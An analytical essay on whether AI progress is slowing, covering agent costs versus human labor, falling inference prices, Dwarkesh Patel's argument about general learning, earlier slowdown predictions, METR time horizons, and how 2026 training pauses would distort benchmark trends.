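METR's time horizons could rise even if longer reasoning makes AI agents too expensive to use on the longest tasks. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. The model o3 costs about $40 an hour at its most economical task length but $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, and it fails half of those. Ord cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

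Ryan Greenblatt replies, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose an agent that could do one-hour tasks for $12 becomes able to do eight-hour tasks for $96. An engineer would charge $120 and $960, so the agent is still ten times cheaper. Greenblatt would worry only if the agent's cost rose as a share of the human cost. He suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't depend on such a rise, but his charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they aren't evidence for this.

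In the comments on the same post, Greenblatt adds that METR's cost curves show what happens when someone stops an agent early. An agent designed for a small budget would probably do better, so Ord's method may overstate the cost of a given time horizon.

AI prices also fall quickly once a capability exists. In February 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated that they were falling 5- to 10-fold each year, and by September 2026 it put the yearly fall at 13-fold. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model needed 43 million output tokens (fragments of text) in April 2025 but 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost.

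High costs would therefore mostly delay the practical use of a new capability rather than prevent it. If the first version costs ten times as much as a human and the price falls tenfold a year, it reaches the human price after a year. The delay grows only if each new capability starts out more expensive, relative to human labor, than the last. There is some sign of this in Ord's data, but they cover too few models to establish it. A participant in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* also doubts that a task twice as long is worth only twice as much. If a task's value rises faster than its length, customers might accept higher hourly costs.

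### Patel's argument about general learning

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks the need for so many training tasks reveals a deeper weakness. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes an industry that builds practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't have to practice using every program they might need. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work is not close.

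One of his examples is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but another lab might prepare its slides differently, and every job includes many small tasks like this. Training a model separately for each one would cost more than it was worth.

One objection is that developers can train a skill once and copy it to every user, which is more efficient than having each copy of the model learn it. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

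Another objection is that developers need this narrow training only until they have built an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn generally. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. Patel's answer looks weaker since AI helped prove a conjecture in 2026 that had been open for 167 years. But computers can check a proof, and checking whether a new algorithm learns well in unfamiliar situations is much harder.

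The capability data give Patel some support. Developers probably hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at WeirdML, and scores on it rose in a straight line while progress on other measures sped up. If skills transferred easily, training on mathematics and code should have sped up progress on WeirdML too.

Patel also cites revenue as evidence, observing that AI companies earned about one ten-thousandth as much as the world's knowledge workers, who make tens of trillions of dollars a year. The gap has since narrowed quickly, with Anthropic's annualised revenue approaching $45 billion by May 2026, but knowledge workers still earn several hundred times as much as AI companies.

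Patel's argument implies that the benchmarks overstate progress towards AI that can adapt to a new job without special training. It doesn't imply that benchmark progress will slow, because developers can keep adding skills as long as they can pay for the training. He still expects human-like AI within a decade or two.

### How earlier slowdown predictions turned out

The AI slowdown that news reports predicted in November 2024 didn't happen. The reports warned that AI was hitting a "wall" because larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains. They were partly right about OpenAI, which built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis. But the ECI record rose by about 7 points between December 2024 and August 2025. Reasoning training sustained progress, and it was already public when the reports appeared, because OpenAI had released o1-preview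 two months earlier.

The same worry returned when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published the next day, called the release underwhelming. OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was probably the largest model in the world, yet other models beat it on many tasks. It was still far better than the original GPT-4, scoring 69% on a benchmark of difficult science questions where GPT-4 had scored 31%.

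Transformer left open whether progress would slow. It quoted Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI, who argued that reasoning was a better use of compute in 2025 but that pre-training would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. His view has held up well. Reasoning models drove progress through 2025, and in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's base models improved sharply after the company fixed its pre-training problems.

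A forecast about METR's time horizons is harder to score. After METR revised its data in January 2026, one analyst predicted that the doubling time, then about three and a half months, would return to seven months by the end of the year as reinforcement learning came to use a sizeable share of compute. In February, Opus 4.6's horizon was 719 minutes, almost twice the roughly 370 minutes it would have been if horizons had doubled every seven months since Opus 4.5. That doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast allowed for a gradual slowdown and the measurements for both models are imprecise.

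METR has since had too few long tasks to measure newer models well. The result may also depend on the choice of success rate. Some readers of METR's data for the 80% success rate thought that the older, slower trend had already returned after o3 in 2025. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but it can't show whether a forecast about time horizons was right.

The limits behind these predictions were real or at least plausible, but forecasters wrongly assumed that nothing would replace the gains from a fading method. However, all the predictions concern the same two years of progress, so their failures are not independent evidence that a replacement will always appear. A replacement that arrives just in time also keeps progress steady without accelerating it.

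### How training pauses affect the data

Voluntary pauses could make AI progress appear to slow even if there were no technical limit. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic said it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and, according to press reports, shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

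The current ECI trend is 14 points a year. A ten-week halt would leave the record score about 2.7 points below that trend, and so would four months of growth at the older rate of 6 points a year. A single score at the end of the four months would therefore look about the same in either case. Later scores would differ, because after a pause the record should rise by 14 points a year again from a lower level, while in a lasting slowdown it would keep falling further behind the trend.

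Even that comparison could mislead for a few months. Researchers can keep designing methods during a pause, so the first models trained afterwards may improve unusually fast and look like a new acceleration. If a company shelves a finished model, the public record will understate how good its best model is.

If developers published when each model finished training and how long they had paused beforehand, analysts could measure progress per month of active training and compare companies that paused with those that didn't. Without that information, if the ECI record is still 166 on 1 January 2027, at the bottom of the range projected from the current trend, it would be weak evidence that methods or compute had run out.
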